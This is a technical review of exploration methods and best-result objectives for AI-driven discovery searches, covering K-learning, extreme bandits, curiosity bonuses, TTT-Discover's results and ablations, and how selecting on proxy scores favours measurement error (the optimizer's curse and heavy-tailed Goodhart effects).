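In *Planning with General Objective Functions*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues solve the more general problem of maximising the k-th highest reward on a path in a deterministic system. An ordinary Bellman recursion isn't enough even in this setting, so they fix a threshold, use dynamic programming to find the path with the most rewards at or above it, and look for the highest threshold that some path reaches at least k times.

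Veviurko and colleagues tested their method in a simulated maze in which a ball must roll to a goal. The reward rises towards the goal but is available only in some cells. When rewarded cells were far apart, standard algorithms tended to settle in one of them, while the maximum-reward versions reached the goal at every spacing. The researchers had tuned the reward using the standard algorithms, so tuning doesn't explain the difference. In a maze that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, their method still worked, but the 2020 recursion gave very inconsistent results. On two tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck to a target, the standard algorithm failed entirely, while their method learned to reach the goal.

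One of their explanations is directly about exploration. An agent that adds up rewards gives up reward when it leaves a good cell, whereas an agent that counts only its highest reward has already secured that cell's reward and loses nothing by leaving. But this only makes the agent indifferent between staying and leaving, as long as it doesn't know of anything better. Something else has to make it leave, such as the bonus for random behaviour in one of the algorithms they used. Their other explanation is about learning speed rather than exploration. When the immediate reward is the highest available, the learning target is that reward itself and doesn't change each time the estimates of later values are revised.

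### Putting the exponential on beliefs

The exponential becomes an exploration method when the average inside it runs over beliefs rather than outcomes. Let μ be a source's unknown mean reward. Instead of log E[exp(βR)], the learner computes

(1/β) log E[exp(βμ)],

where E now averages over the values of μ that the data leave plausible. At β = 5, the known gamble is worth 0.1, because its mean is certain. The sealed source is worth 0.551 before the first draw, and 0 or 1 afterwards. The two options that J_β could not tell apart now have different values.

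O'Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, built a method called K-learning on this idea. Its simplest case is a bandit with A sources. If the learner's belief about source i is a normal distribution with mean m_i and variance s_i², the source's K-value is

K_i = m_i + βs_i²/2.

This has the same form as the formula for normally distributed rewards, with s_i² measuring the learner's uncertainty about the mean reward instead of the spread of single rewards. If single rewards have variance σ² and the learner's initial belief about the mean has the same variance, then s_i² = σ²/(n_i + 1) after n_i draws. Under the ordinary entropic objective, the bonus for spread stays at βσ²/2 however many times the learner draws. In K-learning, the bonus falls to a hundredth of that after 99 draws.

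The learner picks source i with probability proportional to exp(βK_i). A short calculation shows how large β should be. The highest mean is at most (1/β) log Σ exp(βμ_i). Averaging over beliefs, and moving the average inside the logarithm, gives an upper limit on the expected highest mean of

(1/β) log Σ exp(βK_i) = Σ π_i K_i + H(π)/β,

where π_i is the probability of picking source i and H(π) is the entropy of the choice, which is at most log A. The learner's own expected reward is Σ π_i m_i. Its expected regret against always picking the best source is therefore at most

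(log A)/β + (β/2) Σ π_i s_i²

on each trial. A small β makes the choices too random, and a large β makes the learner too optimistic about sources it hardly knows. Over T trials the variances shrink quickly enough for the second term to add up to no more than βσ²A(1 + log T)/2. The best constant β is then

β = √(2T log A / (σ²A(1 + log T))),

and the total regret is at most σ√(2AT log A (1 + log T)).

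With ten sources and σ = 1, this gives a β of 21 and a regret of at most 0.22 per trial over 10,000 trials. Over a million trials, β is 176 and the regret is at most 0.026 per trial. If the learner doesn't know T in advance, it can raise β roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of trials so far. The bonus for a source it keeps drawing still shrinks, because the variance falls faster than β rises, while the bonus for a neglected source grows until the learner returns to it. Under the ordinary entropic objective, the same schedule would give known randomness a growing bonus.

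K-learning extends this to problems with several steps by passing K-values back through a Bellman recursion, so a state can be valuable because it leads to poorly understood states later. For S states, A actions, episodes of length L and T steps in total, O'Donoghue proves that the regret, averaged over the learner's prior beliefs, grows no faster than L^(3/2)·√(SAT), apart from logarithmic factors, so the regret per step goes to zero as T grows. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a well-specified prior, and these conditions don't hold when a language model searches over programs.

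O'Donoghue (2023) adapted the idea to neural networks in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*. The algorithm treats training as a game between the policy and the risk parameter β, in which each reduces one part of an upper bound on regret, so β adjusts during training instead of following a fixed schedule. It did well on DeepSea, a grid designed so that random actions almost never reach the reward. Epistemic uncertainty is difficult to estimate in this setting, because a bandit algorithm can compute it from the number of times each arm was drawn, but a neural network has no such count and needs a substitute.

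### Allocating trials when only the maximum counts

K-learning explores to find the highest mean reward. Cicirello and Smith (2005), in *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, instead sought the highest single reward across all trials. Each source of reward was a randomised method for solving scheduling problems, and each trial was one restart of a method. They assumed that high rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the maximum of many draws when tails are light. Under their assumptions, the number of trials given to the source that looks best should grow double exponentially relative to the others. They approximated this by choosing sources with a Boltzmann distribution whose temperature falls exponentially. On two kinds of scheduling problem, this rule beat alternatives that shifted trials to the leading source faster or more slowly.

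That is a very greedy strategy, and its success depends on rewards having light tails. Suppose one source always gives a reward of at least 1, and the reward exceeds r with probability 1/r³. Its mean is 1.5. A second source gives nothing nine times in ten, and the rest of the time its reward exceeds r with probability 1/r^1.5, so its mean is only 0.3. Over a thousand draws, the expected maximum is about 13.5 from the first source and about 58 from the second. J_β can't be used to choose between them, because it is infinite for both at any positive β.

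Carpentier and Valko's algorithm for extreme bandits, ExtremeHunter, estimates the tails instead. It draws from every source a minimum number of times and uses the largest results to estimate the exponent α and the scale C in

P(R > r) ≈ C·r^(−α).

It then computes an optimistic estimate of each source's expected maximum over the whole run and draws from the source with the highest estimate. The optimism covers uncertainty about α and C, so it shrinks with data. The randomness of the rewards themselves still counts in full, because a heavy tail raises the expected maximum.

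The guarantee requires α to be above 1, so that the means are finite. It also requires each tail to approach the power law at a minimum rate, and the learner must know a lower limit on that rate. Under these conditions, the shortfall against always drawing from the heaviest-tailed source shrinks to zero as a fraction of that strategy's expected maximum. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou proved in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2016) that, without assumptions about the tails, no policy is guaranteed to do as well as that strategy in the long run.

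Bayesian optimisation is a method for expensive tests, such as laboratory experiments, in which a statistical model predicts the score of every untested candidate. It usually assumes that testing the same candidate twice gives the same score, so all the spread in a prediction is ignorance. A common way to choose the next test, popularised by Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, is *expected improvement*:

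EI = E[max(R − r_best, 0)],

where r_best is the best score so far. This is the same expected gain that Weitzman's rule compares with the fee for a draw. For a normal prediction with mean m and standard deviation s,

EI = (m − r_best)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (m − r_best)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the record is 0.80. The model predicts 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.02 for one candidate and 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20 for another. Both predictions are one standard deviation below the record, so each candidate has a 16 per cent chance of beating it. But the expected improvement is 0.0017 for the more certain candidate and 0.017 for the less certain one, so the search should test the less certain one. If the record were only 0.50, the expected improvements would be 0.28 and 0.14, and the more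 certain candidate would rank first. The entropic objective with a fixed β would rank the two candidates the same way in both cases, because it does not depend on the record.

Maximizing expected improvement both seeks extremes and explores. Testing a candidate reveals its score, so its expected improvement drops to zero. But the rule considers only the next test, so it assigns no value to a candidate that can't beat the record but would reveal where better ones are. If scores are noisy and the model includes that noise in its prediction, expected improvement partly reflects chance.

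### Adding disagreement to the entropic objective

In TTT-Discover, a program scores each candidate, and most of these scores are deterministic. The spread of scores in a batch comes from the sampler's random choices. The entropic objective favours the best of those choices but does not identify regions that the model knows little about. Two projects from 2026 add a signal to identify such regions and compare the result with the entropic objective alone.

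Riaz and colleagues train five small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on top of one frozen language model, and measure how much the five disagree about each next token (a word or part of a word). The measure is

MI = H(average of the five predictions) − average of the five H(prediction),

where H is entropy. With two adapters and two possible tokens, suppose both adapters give each token a probability of one half. The average prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does each adapter's, so the measure is zero. The adapters agree that the choice is open. If one adapter is certain of one token and the other is certain of the other, the average still has an entropy of one bit but each adapter's is zero, so the measure is one bit. A single network could not distinguish these cases.

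Most tokens in a program are routine, so the method averages the measure over the 7 per cent of positions with the most disagreement. It standardises these averages within each group of candidates and adds a multiple of them to the entropic advantages. In early trials, the adapters became nearly identical within two or three rounds and the signal vanished. Riaz and colleagues therefore added a regulariser that pushes the adapters to respond to different features of their input.

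Riaz and colleagues ran the method once on each of four mathematical problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 384 candidates per run. It found a better solution than the entropic objective alone on three problems and a slightly worse one on the fourth. Its solutions were also more varied. To measure this, they sorted correct programs into families with a list of text patterns and calculated the entropy of the distribution across families. In the last round, the entropy was 1.1 to 1.7 bits with the bonus and 0.5 to 0.7 bits without it. Without the bonus, a single family made up 82 to 93 per cent of the programs. On one problem, 18 of the method's 30 best programs used an idea that appeared in only one of the baseline's 30 best.

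The evidence that the disagreement bonus caused the improvement is weaker. The only ablation, on packing 26 circles into a square, removes the regulariser. Disagreement then falls from 0.022 to 0.0000066, which eliminates the bonus too, and the best score drops from 2.6359 to 2.6302. Losing either component could have caused the drop, and a run with the regulariser but no bonus would have separated their effects. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the baseline on this problem had one adapter or five.

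An additional feature stops a candidate's reasoning early when disagreement is low. Riaz and colleagues used it on two problems and switched it off on the other two after comparing results. On the second autocorrelation problem, where they switched it off, the method scored 0.8563 without early stopping and 0.8415 with it, while the baseline scored 0.8532. The count of three wins out of four therefore depends on a choice they made after seeing the scores.

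A deeper difference is that K-learning's bonus measures uncertainty about reward and shrinks as rewards are observed. Disagreement between the adapters is about what to write next, which is different from uncertainty about how well the text will score. The regulariser also keeps the adapters apart regardless of the data, so they can still disagree when little uncertainty about reward remains.

### Adding curiosity

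*CURIO* gives a language model a bonus based on prediction errors. A small network predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just written. The error, standardised over each round of training, becomes the bonus for that token, but only if the token was not the model's most likely one. The weight on the bonus starts at a chosen value and declines during the run. With the weight at zero, the method is TTT-Discover, which serves as the control.

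The tests cover six mathematical problems and a task of removing noise from single-cell gene data, with up to 25,600 candidates per run and three runs per setting. Curiosity improved the average result on five of the six mathematical problems at every model size and tied on circle packing. It also improved the main score on the gene data. These are the averages for two of the mathematical problems:

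| Model size | Erdős bound (lower is better), control | Erdős bound, with curiosity | Hadamard matrix score (higher is better), control | Hadamard matrix score, with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.380995 | 0.380932 | 0.5809 | 0.6048 |
| 14 billion | 0.380979 | 0.380919 | 0.5864 | 0.6061 |
| 235 billion | 0.380918 | 0.380880 | 0.7846 | 0.9284 |

The gains are consistent, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. An ablation on the 14-billion-parameter model compared starting curiosity weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. A weight of 0.3 worked best on the autocorrelation problems and 0.5 on the other tasks tested, while 0.8 did worse than no curiosity on some tasks. *CURIO*'s main results use the best weight from that comparison for each of these tasks, which favours the method over a control that has no such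 setting.

The programs were more varied with curiosity, though the measure covers only their length, number of lines and characters. On circle packing, variety was higher throughout, but the best score was no better.

Prediction error is an unreliable sign of ignorance, because inherently unpredictable randomness also produces it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. A reward for surprising observations makes the agent keep the display, whatever the discount factor. So does one bonus for rarely seen observations,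 if the run lasts at least 64 steps. In both cases the agent earns its bonus from known noise instead of finding out whether the alarm will ring.

*CURIO*'s signal could have the same fault. Its network's input is one internal state and one token rather than the whole text, so some errors will remain however long it is trained. The paper acknowledges that a large error may come from the network's limited capacity or from changes in the language model, and that it doesn't show a solution is new or promising.

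The control runs in *CURIO* also show how well the entropic objective can perform alone. They use a model of the same size as Riaz and colleagues', on the same four problems, but with a far larger budget. In the next table, higher scores are better, and the scores for the first autocorrelation problem and the Erdős problem are 1 divided by the bound.

| Problem | Entropic alone, 384 candidates | With disagreement bonus, 384 candidates | Entropic alone, up to 25,600 candidates |
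|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation 1 | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.6642 |
| Autocorrelation 2 | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.9463 |
| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 2.63598 |
| Erdős | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 2.6247 |

On circle packing, the bonus with 384 candidates matched the score that the entropic objective reached with the larger budget. On the other three problems, the larger budget improved the score far more than the bonus did. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different group sizes and adapters. It suggests that the plateau in Riaz and colleagues' baseline was partly due to stopping early, and that an exploration signal may reduce the number of candidates needed without being necessary for progress. *CURIO*'s gains at the full budget suggest that the entropic objective leaves some room for improvement even at that budget.

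Neither signal helps when every candidate in a group has the same reward. *CURIO* drops such groups before training. Riaz and colleagues also drop them, and their bonus would be zero anyway because they scale it by the average size of the group's advantages. Where rewards are flat, the search must rely on new random samples and on its archive. TTT-Discover picks starting points from its archive partly by the best reward that earlier attempts from each point achieved.

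## What happened when discovery systems optimised for the best result

TTT-Discover favours the best outcome both in the objective that trains the model and in the rule that picks which earlier solutions to build on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it mainly with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI language model with about 120 billion parameters. They trained the model for 50 steps on one problem at a time.

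At each step, the program picks eight starting solutions from its archive, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each, for a total of 512. Each attempt consists of long reasoning followed by code. The program scores the results, uses the KL-budget rule to weight the attempts within each group of 64, and makes one update to a small adapter. It then stores the two best new solutions from each group. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

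### Choosing where to start

The program ranks every solution s in the archive by

score(s) = Q(s) + c·D·P(s)·√(1 + T)/(1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the highest reward among the solutions the model has produced from s, or the reward of s if the search has not started from it yet. P(s) is a prior that falls in equal steps from the best solution in the archive to the worst and sums to 1. T is the total number of starts so far, and n(s) is the number of starts from s or its descendants. D is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards in the archive, and the constant c is 1.

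The formula adapts PUCT, the rule the game-playing program AlphaZero uses to decide which moves to examine. AlphaZero averages the results of the simulated games that pass through a move. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum because a discovery needs only one good outcome from a starting point. Suppose 63 of the 64 attempts from one solution score 0.1 and the other scores 0.8, while all 64 attempts from a second solution score 0.5. The averages are 0.11 and 0.50, so a rule based on the average would return to the second solution. The maxima are 0.80 and 0.50, so TTT-Discover prefers the first.

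The solution that scored 0.8 also joins the archive as a starting point, so favouring its parent for a high Q(s) assumes that the parent will produce another one like it. Q(s) never falls, even when later attempts fail, so the search moves elsewhere only because the last term of the score shrinks with each visit.

This visit bonus shrinks as the search proceeds. If the archive begins with one solution and each start adds two, the bonus for the top-ranked solution before its first visit is D/√(1 + T). That is a third of the reward range after eight starts and about 5 per cent of it after 392, the number completed before the last step. Even 5 per cent is large compared with the differences in reward among the leading solutions, so visit counts matter more than those differences. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, if the worst solution in the archive gives the trivial bound of 0.5, one visit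 to the top solution near the end of the run lowers its score by about 0.016, nearly 50 times the reward gained by beating the previous record.

The program also spreads the search by never picking a solution and one of its ancestors or descendants in the same step.

### Results by domain

The next table compares TTT-Discover with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same untrained model, and with the best result before it.

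| Problem | TTT-Discover | Best of 25,600 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380906 | 0.380924, AlphaEvolve |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50287 | 1.51004 | 1.50314, ThetaEvolve |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9591 | 0.9344 | 0.9610, AlphaEvolve |
| TriMul kernel on H100, µs (lower) | 1,161 | 5,390 | 1,371, human |
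| MLA-Decode kernel on MI300X, µs (lower) | 1,669 | 2,286 | 1,654, human |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher) | 567,062 | 554,171 | 566,997, human |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher) | 848,414,228 | 772,429,752 | 848,373,282, ALE-Agent |
| Denoising of blood-cell data (higher) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64, MAGIC |

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models with fixed weights rewrite programs. ThetaEvolve also trains its model during the search and reached 1.50314 by refining AlphaEvolve's construction.

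The Erdős problem concerns ways to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets. For each difference k, one counts the pairs, with one number from each set, that differ by k. The goal is to find how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n is large. Mathematicians know that the answer is above 0.379005, so the new bound closed about 2.5 per cent of the remaining gap. Its improvement on AlphaEvolve's bound was still 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the best human bound. The best of 25,600 untrained attempts also beat AlphaEvolve, by three-eighths as much as the new bound did. Anyone can check the new bound by evaluating the construction, a function with 600 steps, so it doesn't matter that the result came from a single successful run.

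TTT-Discover set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality, and on circle packing it only matched the best known results.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method made its largest gains over plain sampling on TriMul, a matrix operation used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. GPUMODE, which runs kernel-writing competitions, ranks entries separately for each type of processor. The researchers timed kernels only on the H100 during training, but their kernels also beat the best human entries on the other three processors. On the A100, their kernel ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The GPUMODE organisers judged the approach similar to the best human one but better executed, and warned that its use of 16-bit numbers could cause instability in full workloads.

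The other kernel task, MLA-Decode, is part of the DeepSeek language models. On three MI300X machines, the TTT-Discover kernels were between 0.2 and 1.0 per cent slower than the top human entry, which is within the measurement error. The researchers had trained on H200 timings because they could not rent enough MI300X processors, and hoped the kernels would transfer.

Both AtCoder contests were already over, so TTT-Discover's scores are compared with those that humans achieved under contest conditions. In the geometry contest, TTT-Discover started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth, and scored 65 points (0.01 per cent) more than the human winner. In the scheduling contest, it started from scratch and beat the human winner's score by 0.09 per cent.

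The denoising task removes measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells. The search began with the code of MAGIC, a widely used method. TTT-Discover scored 0.71 on one dataset and 0.73 on a second. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 and 0.71 with the same untrained model and the same number of attempts. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the context limit cut off many of its answers, so the gap might be smaller in a fair comparison. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores on such metrics may not lead to new biological insights.

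### What the kernel ablation separates

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on the H100 kernel. Every version made the same number of attempts. These are the best runtimes in microseconds:

| Training | With the archive | Starting from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Entropic objective, β = 2 | 1,484 | not tested |
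| Expected reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

The full system's time is 1,203 here and not 1,161 because these timings come from the researchers' own evaluator, not the official leaderboard.

With the archive, the adaptive entropic objective cut the runtime by 39 per cent compared with expected reward. Without the archive, the difference was 1 per cent. The archive alone cut the runtime from 5,352 to 2,061, and adding expected-reward training reduced it by only another 4 per cent. So training contributed little here unless it favoured the best attempts, and the choice of objective made little difference unless the model could build on earlier solutions.

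This dependence probably arises because a very fast kernel combines several improvements. If the model has to find all of them in one attempt, even the best of 512 attempts may contain only one or two, so giving that attempt more weight doesn't help much. With the archive, each improvement becomes the starting point for the next. The exact rule for choosing starting points seems less important than having an archive. The adaptive objective still reached 1,329 when the program usually picked the best solution and explored at random 10 per cent of the time.

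Each figure is for the best kernel from a single run, with no repeats. Luck probably can't explain the gap between 2,061 and 5,352, but it may explain the gap between 1,203 and 1,484. In Zhou and colleagues' circuit experiments, results varied about as much between single runs as between the settings being compared. The comparison with β = 2 has another weakness because the strength of a fixed β depends on the units of the reward, and the paper specifies the reward only as proportional to the inverse of the runtime.

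### The archive and training on mathematics problems

Later work repeated part of this ablation on three mathematics problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, ran TTT-Discover's archive search with fixed model weights. They then added a written memory. Every few steps, the model summarises which coding mistakes to avoid and which ideas have raised scores, and later prompts include these notes. With the earlier results for gpt-oss-120b, this gives four versions to compare:

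| Version | Erdős (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25,600 | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| Archive only | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| Archive and entropic training | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Archive and memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

The archive helped on both autocorrelation problems but did worse than independent attempts on the Erdős problem, so its large effect on the kernel doesn't carry over to every problem. Entropic training improved on the archive alone in all three columns. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, entropic training helped on two problems and made almost no difference on the first autocorrelation inequality.

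The memory version beat training on all three problems with both models. But Liu and colleagues copied the trained scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the training, and they report one score for each setting. Their ablation suggests that chance plays a part, because removing either half of the memory made almost no difference on the Erdős problem but eliminated nearly all the gain on the first autocorrelation inequality. On the smaller model, combining memory with training did worse than either alone.

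These runs show that a search can do well without any training objective if it reuses its best results. They don't compare the entropic objective with expected reward, so they don't test whether the kernel finding holds for mathematics.

### A case in which training did worse than sampling

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, February 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about training. Barnes trained gpt-oss-120b on 80 tasks from KernelBench, in which a model must write faster code for standard operations. He then compared sampling with further training on five other tasks, giving each method 320 attempts. Sampling 64 kernels per task produced at least one correct kernel that was faster than the reference for each of the five tasks. In one training run, the share of successful attempts peaked at 42.5 per cent after two steps and fell to 36.3 per cent after the third. When Barnes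 trained on each task separately, performance on four of the five also peaked within two steps.

Barnes's explanation is over-sharpening, in which the updates concentrate the model on mediocre kernels that happened to work early and so destroy the variety needed to find the best ones. The decline after two steps fits this account, but the headline comparison of 100 per cent success for sampling against 30.6 per cent for training exaggerates the damage because it uses a different measure for each. The first figure is the share of tasks with at least one success in 64 attempts, and the second is the share of single attempts that succeed. By the second measure, sampling scored 39.8 per cent. On five harder tasks, the model scored 16.3 per cent after one training step, against 36.9 for sampling, but it had scored only 17.5 before any training, so most of that gap must have another cause.

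Barnes also found that the correlation between a kernel's speed-up and the model's surprise at it became more negative during training, and took this as growing confidence in bad kernels. But as Barnes defines the measure, a negative correlation means that surprise is lower for faster kernels.

The archive is a better explanation for why 50 steps helped TTT-Discover than sparse rewards, which Barnes suggests. Barnes contrasts sparse rewards with kernel speeds, which give detailed feedback on every attempt, but TTT-Discover's kernel task also uses speed as its reward. Barnes trained without an archive, on a form of average reward, and that combination also gained almost nothing over sampling in the ablation on the H100 kernel. The budgets also differ by a factor of 80, and Barnes notes that the entropic objective and the archive remain untested in this setting.

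Barnes also writes that TTT-Discover lacks a comparison with best of N at matched compute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do report the best of 25,600 attempts for most of their problems, but they matched only the number of attempts, and training takes compute beyond what is needed to generate them. Liu and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B used about six times as much compute as their memory search for the same number of candidates. Barnes's own comparison also matches only the number of attempts, so neither paper compares the methods at equal compute. If matching attempts is enough, TTT-Discover already has the comparison that Barnes says it lacks.

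A stricter comparison would probably not change the result on the H100 kernel. For normally distributed rewards, drawing six times as many candidates raises the expected best only from about 4.1 to 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is unlikely to cut the runtime from 5,390 microseconds to 1,161. On the Erdős problem, where sampling was already close, the extra draws might change the result.

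### Training a small model to guide a large one

Another way to reduce the cost is to train a smaller model. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026), Jiang, Qu and colleagues train only the small model that suggests changes, such as a different order for placing pieces, while a large, fixed model writes the programs. They use the entropic objective, and the archive again ranks starting points by their best results.

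The main test of cost was Polyomino Packing, in which a program fits irregular pieces into as little space as possible and scores up to 100. The guided search, with gpt-oss-120b writing the programs and an 8-billion-parameter model as the guide, scored 83.19 for about $120. TTT-Discover, which trained gpt-oss-120b itself, scored 83.72 for about $283. The guided search made 3,840 attempts at about 3 cents each, while TTT-Discover made 25,600 at about 1 cent each, so the guided search was cheaper only because it made fewer attempts. A TTT-Discover run with 3,840 attempts would show whether the guide itself made the search more efficient.

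Using a stronger model, GLM-5.2, to write the programs raised the score to 91.89. The next table shows what happened when Jiang, Qu and colleagues changed parts of this version.

| Version | Polyomino score (higher is better) | TriMul runtime, µs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B guide | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Untrained 8B guide | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained guide that also sees a second solution | 82.12 | 1,167 |
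| 8B model trained to write the programs itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |

Most of the performance came from the large model, since even an untrained guide did far better than the small model alone. Training the guide added 7 points on Polyomino but only about 2 per cent on the kernel. On both tasks, showing the guide a second solution from the archive had a larger effect than training, but it improved the result on one task and worsened it on the other. Each setting has only one result, so it is hard to tell how much of this would recur in repeat runs.

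### Rewarding only new records

In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), rewarding only new records worked less well than using several reward levels. The paper tested three tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the starting baseline and 1 is the best human result. Training that gave a reward of 1 for beating the best score so far, and 0 otherwise, reached an average of 0.29. Rewarding any improvement on the baseline reached 0.21. The best version, which reached 1.03, used several reward levels and gave the highest to scores at or above a moving threshold, the 70th percentile.

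The successful reward resembles the top-fraction average with ε = 0.3 and is about as selective as TTT-Discover's KL budget. Its success supports the idea that near misses help a search learn, even though they are worthless as discoveries. But the best version also penalised poor attempts, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

### Replications and later records

Other teams have rerun the method, mostly on a smaller scale. *MLS-Bench* (2026) used 50 steps of four attempts each, or 200 in all. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b for 40 steps of 64 attempts each and completed five of six runs. Neither set-up is large enough to test the original results.

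Later results have beaten several of the records. *Optimization Constants in Mathematics*, a public collection that the mathematician Terence Tao introduced in January 2026, tracks the best known bounds. In early June, its page *Erdős minimum overlap constant* still listed TTT-Discover's result as the best. By late June, a copy of the collection, *A curated collection of optimization constants*, listed 0.380868. Liu and colleagues reported an even lower bound, 0.380862, in October. Their bound of 1.502745 for the first autocorrelation inequality also beats TTT-Discover's, but their result for the second still falls just short of AlphaEvolve's.

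Some of the progress on the Erdős problem may come from using functions with more steps. Haugland's best constructions in *The minimum overlap problem* give bounds that fall from 0.380970 with 35 steps to 0.380926 with 51. AlphaEvolve's construction had 95 steps and TTT-Discover's had 600. Later searches can also build on published solutions, much as TTT-Discover builds on its own archive. *New State-of-the-Art on Erdős' Minimum Overlap Problem*, which had claimed a new record by March, describes AI agents that started from the best constructions known at the time.

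The TriMul record is harder to compare because runtimes depend on the software. Jiang, Qu and colleagues timed TTT-Discover's H100 kernel at 1,262 microseconds with one version of Triton, the language it is written in, and at 1,164 with a later version. That 8 per cent difference is about half of TTT-Discover's original lead over the best human. With the older version, the leading entry on the GPUMODE leaderboard in August 2026 took 1,128 microseconds, and the best kernel by Jiang, Qu and colleagues, from a 14-billion-parameter guide, took 1,129. In the AtCoder scheduling contest, their program scored 850,082,731, about 0.2 per cent more than TTT-Discover's.

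## When the highest score is an error

Anyone can verify TTT-Discover's mathematical records by recomputing each bound from its construction. Many other scores are less exact. Kernel timings vary between runs, and searches for drugs and proteins often rely on a trained model's prediction of a laboratory result. A *proxy reward* is a measured score that a search optimises in place of the quality its users want. A search that keeps the candidate with the highest proxy reward favours good candidates, but also candidates with inflated scores.

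*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even when every estimate is right on average. In one example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some figures for other cases, but the disappointment still shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

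### How selection divides between quality and error

Let V be a candidate's true quality and X the error in its score, so that the proxy reward is V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of any high score. The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the search could measure quality exactly.

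In general, the share of a high score that comes from quality equals quality's share of the variance, σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). If the error's standard deviation were 3, the best of 1,000 would score about 10.2 and have a quality of about 1.0.

Tilting divides the increase in score between quality and error in the same way. Since exp(β(V + X)) = exp(βV)·exp(βX), the tilt acts separately on quality V and error X when they are independent. For normal distributions, it raises average quality by βσ_V² and average error by βσ_X². With both variances equal to 1, β = 2.3 raises the average score to 4.6 and the average quality to 2.3. A larger β raises both averages in the same proportion, so changing β can't make the selection more accurate.

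Error of this kind makes selection less effective but doesn't reverse it. Average quality under the tilt is the slope of quality's own cumulant generating function, and that slope never falls as β rises. True quality can decline with β only if the error has a heavier tail or depends on quality.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when very large errors are rare but not rare enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One of their theorems concerns a search that accepts only candidates scoring at least t. It makes these assumptions:

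- Quality V and error X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*: for large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. A very large sum therefore usually comes from one very large error.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X, so that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, the average quality of the accepted candidates, E[V | V + X ≥ t], approaches the average over all candidates, E[V], as t rises. Extreme selection then does no better than picking a candidate at random. The top-fraction average selects candidates in this way, and a smaller ε means a higher t.

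If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound. Kwa and colleagues also state a version of this result for KL-regularised training that requires only "light" tails. Their definition of "light" includes exponential tails, for which the result can fail. For example, if quality is standard normal and the chance of an error above x is exp(−x), tilting can raise average quality by at most 1, because K(β) becomes infinite at β = 1.

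The next table gives the average true quality of the top-scoring candidates under three hypothetical error distributions. True quality is standard normal in all three cases. The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.

| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
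| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

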